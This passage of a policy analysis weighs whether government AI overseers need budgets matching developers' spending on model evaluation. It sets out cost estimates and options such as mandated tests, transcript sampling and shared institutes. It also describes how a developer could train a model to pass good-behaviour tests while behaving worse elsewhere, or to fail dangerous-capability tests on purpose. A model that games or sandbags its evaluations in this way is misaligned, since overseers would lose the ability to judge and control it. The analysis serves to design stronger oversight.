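One argument for parity is that evaluation becomes more expensive as models become more capable. Long agent tasks already cost from $22,600 to $2.1 million per model in the worked budget. If each task were long enough to take a person a year, 500 runs would cost about $3.6 million at the earlier dollar estimate, raising the high total for an extended evaluation to $9.5 million, or only 1.9% of the cost of the final run. The argument is stronger if the highest token estimate is right, because a set of year-long tasks would then take 56% as much compute as pre-training. Dollar costs would rise to a similar share only if prices per token stopped falling or agents became much less efficient on long tasks.

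Supporters of parity can also point out that only a large budget reveals the upper limit of a model's abilities, and the worked budget supports this argument further. An overseer could spend $4.8 million on reinforcement learning and find no alarming abilities, even though a state that had stolen the model could find many by spending $156 million. Unless smaller runs can predict the results of larger ones, the overseer would need to match the state's spending. Doing so for three models a year would cost $468 million, nearly six times AISI's yearly $80 million.

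A developer can also spend more to influence the result of any check than an overseer spends to run it. For the same $156 million, about 3% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, it could train a model on tasks that resemble an overseer's tests. The model would then score well on tests of good behaviour without behaving as well elsewhere. A dishonest developer could instead train it to fail tests of dangerous abilities.

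An overseer can resist that spending without matching it, because the training works best when the developer knows what the tests look like. Even a new set of long tasks with human baselines would cost far less than $156 million. Keeping the tasks secret is harder, because a closed model normally runs on the developer's own systems, where the developer could record every task. An overseer would need a contract that forbids this, a way to check compliance, or its own copy of the model.

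Faster AI progress makes all three arguments more pressing. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, quoted in Byrne's transcript, AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. If AI speeds up developers' research more than it speeds up testing, an overseer with a fixed budget will have more models to test and less time for each.

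### The case against

Much of what a developer buys is of no use to an overseer, who starts with the finished model and does not have to find out which training methods fail. At OpenAI in 2024, about 90% of research compute went to work other than final training runs. Even at the high estimate, a deep evaluation costs half as much as the final training run but only 5% as much as all research compute.

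This argument is weaker for interpretability and for tests of AI research, where the overseer may have to do its own research. The 17 person-years in the budget cover only a method that worked. If one method in five succeeded, and each failure took as long as the success, the cost of staff time would rise from $4 million to $20 million, excluding compute. An overseer could avoid most of this cost by waiting for others to publish their methods, but it would then be testing new models with year-old methods.

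Overseers could also specify the tests, require developers to run and document them, and check the records. At $8 million per extended evaluation, a developer with five releases a year would spend $40 million, or 0.8% of $5 billion in research compute. Reading 300 randomly chosen transcripts, at half an hour each, would cost the overseer $18,000. If it found nothing wrong, it could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the developer had misreported fewer than 1% of the runs.

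A sample of 300 transcripts from 30,000 runs can catch widespread misreporting, but it can't confirm a claim about very rare failures. One or two concealed failures could reverse the conclusion, and the sample would almost certainly miss them. Software could scan all 30,000 transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to review. The developer could still have left the worst runs out of the records, so the overseer would also need chip or billing logs to confirm how many runs took place.

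Required tests reveal only what someone thought to ask for, so an overseer needs money and access to run its own tests, particularly when a result surprises it. It needs far less than it would to do all the testing itself. It also needs the legal power to require tests, which AISI lacks.

Sharing costs helps most with work that every overseer would otherwise duplicate. Several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. AISI has also published a playbook to help other organisations set up an evaluation platform, based on its two years of building its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like AISI in ten other countries. If all eleven countries split the cost of a deep evaluation equally, each would pay about $23 million at the high estimate.

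Such an arrangement would require governments to trust each other with dangerous findings and developers to let all of them see the results. The White House's request in September 2026 shows that one government can easily interrupt another's access. If each of the eleven institutes did its own deep evaluation, the high estimate would be $2.8 billion for one model, more than five times the cost of its final training run.
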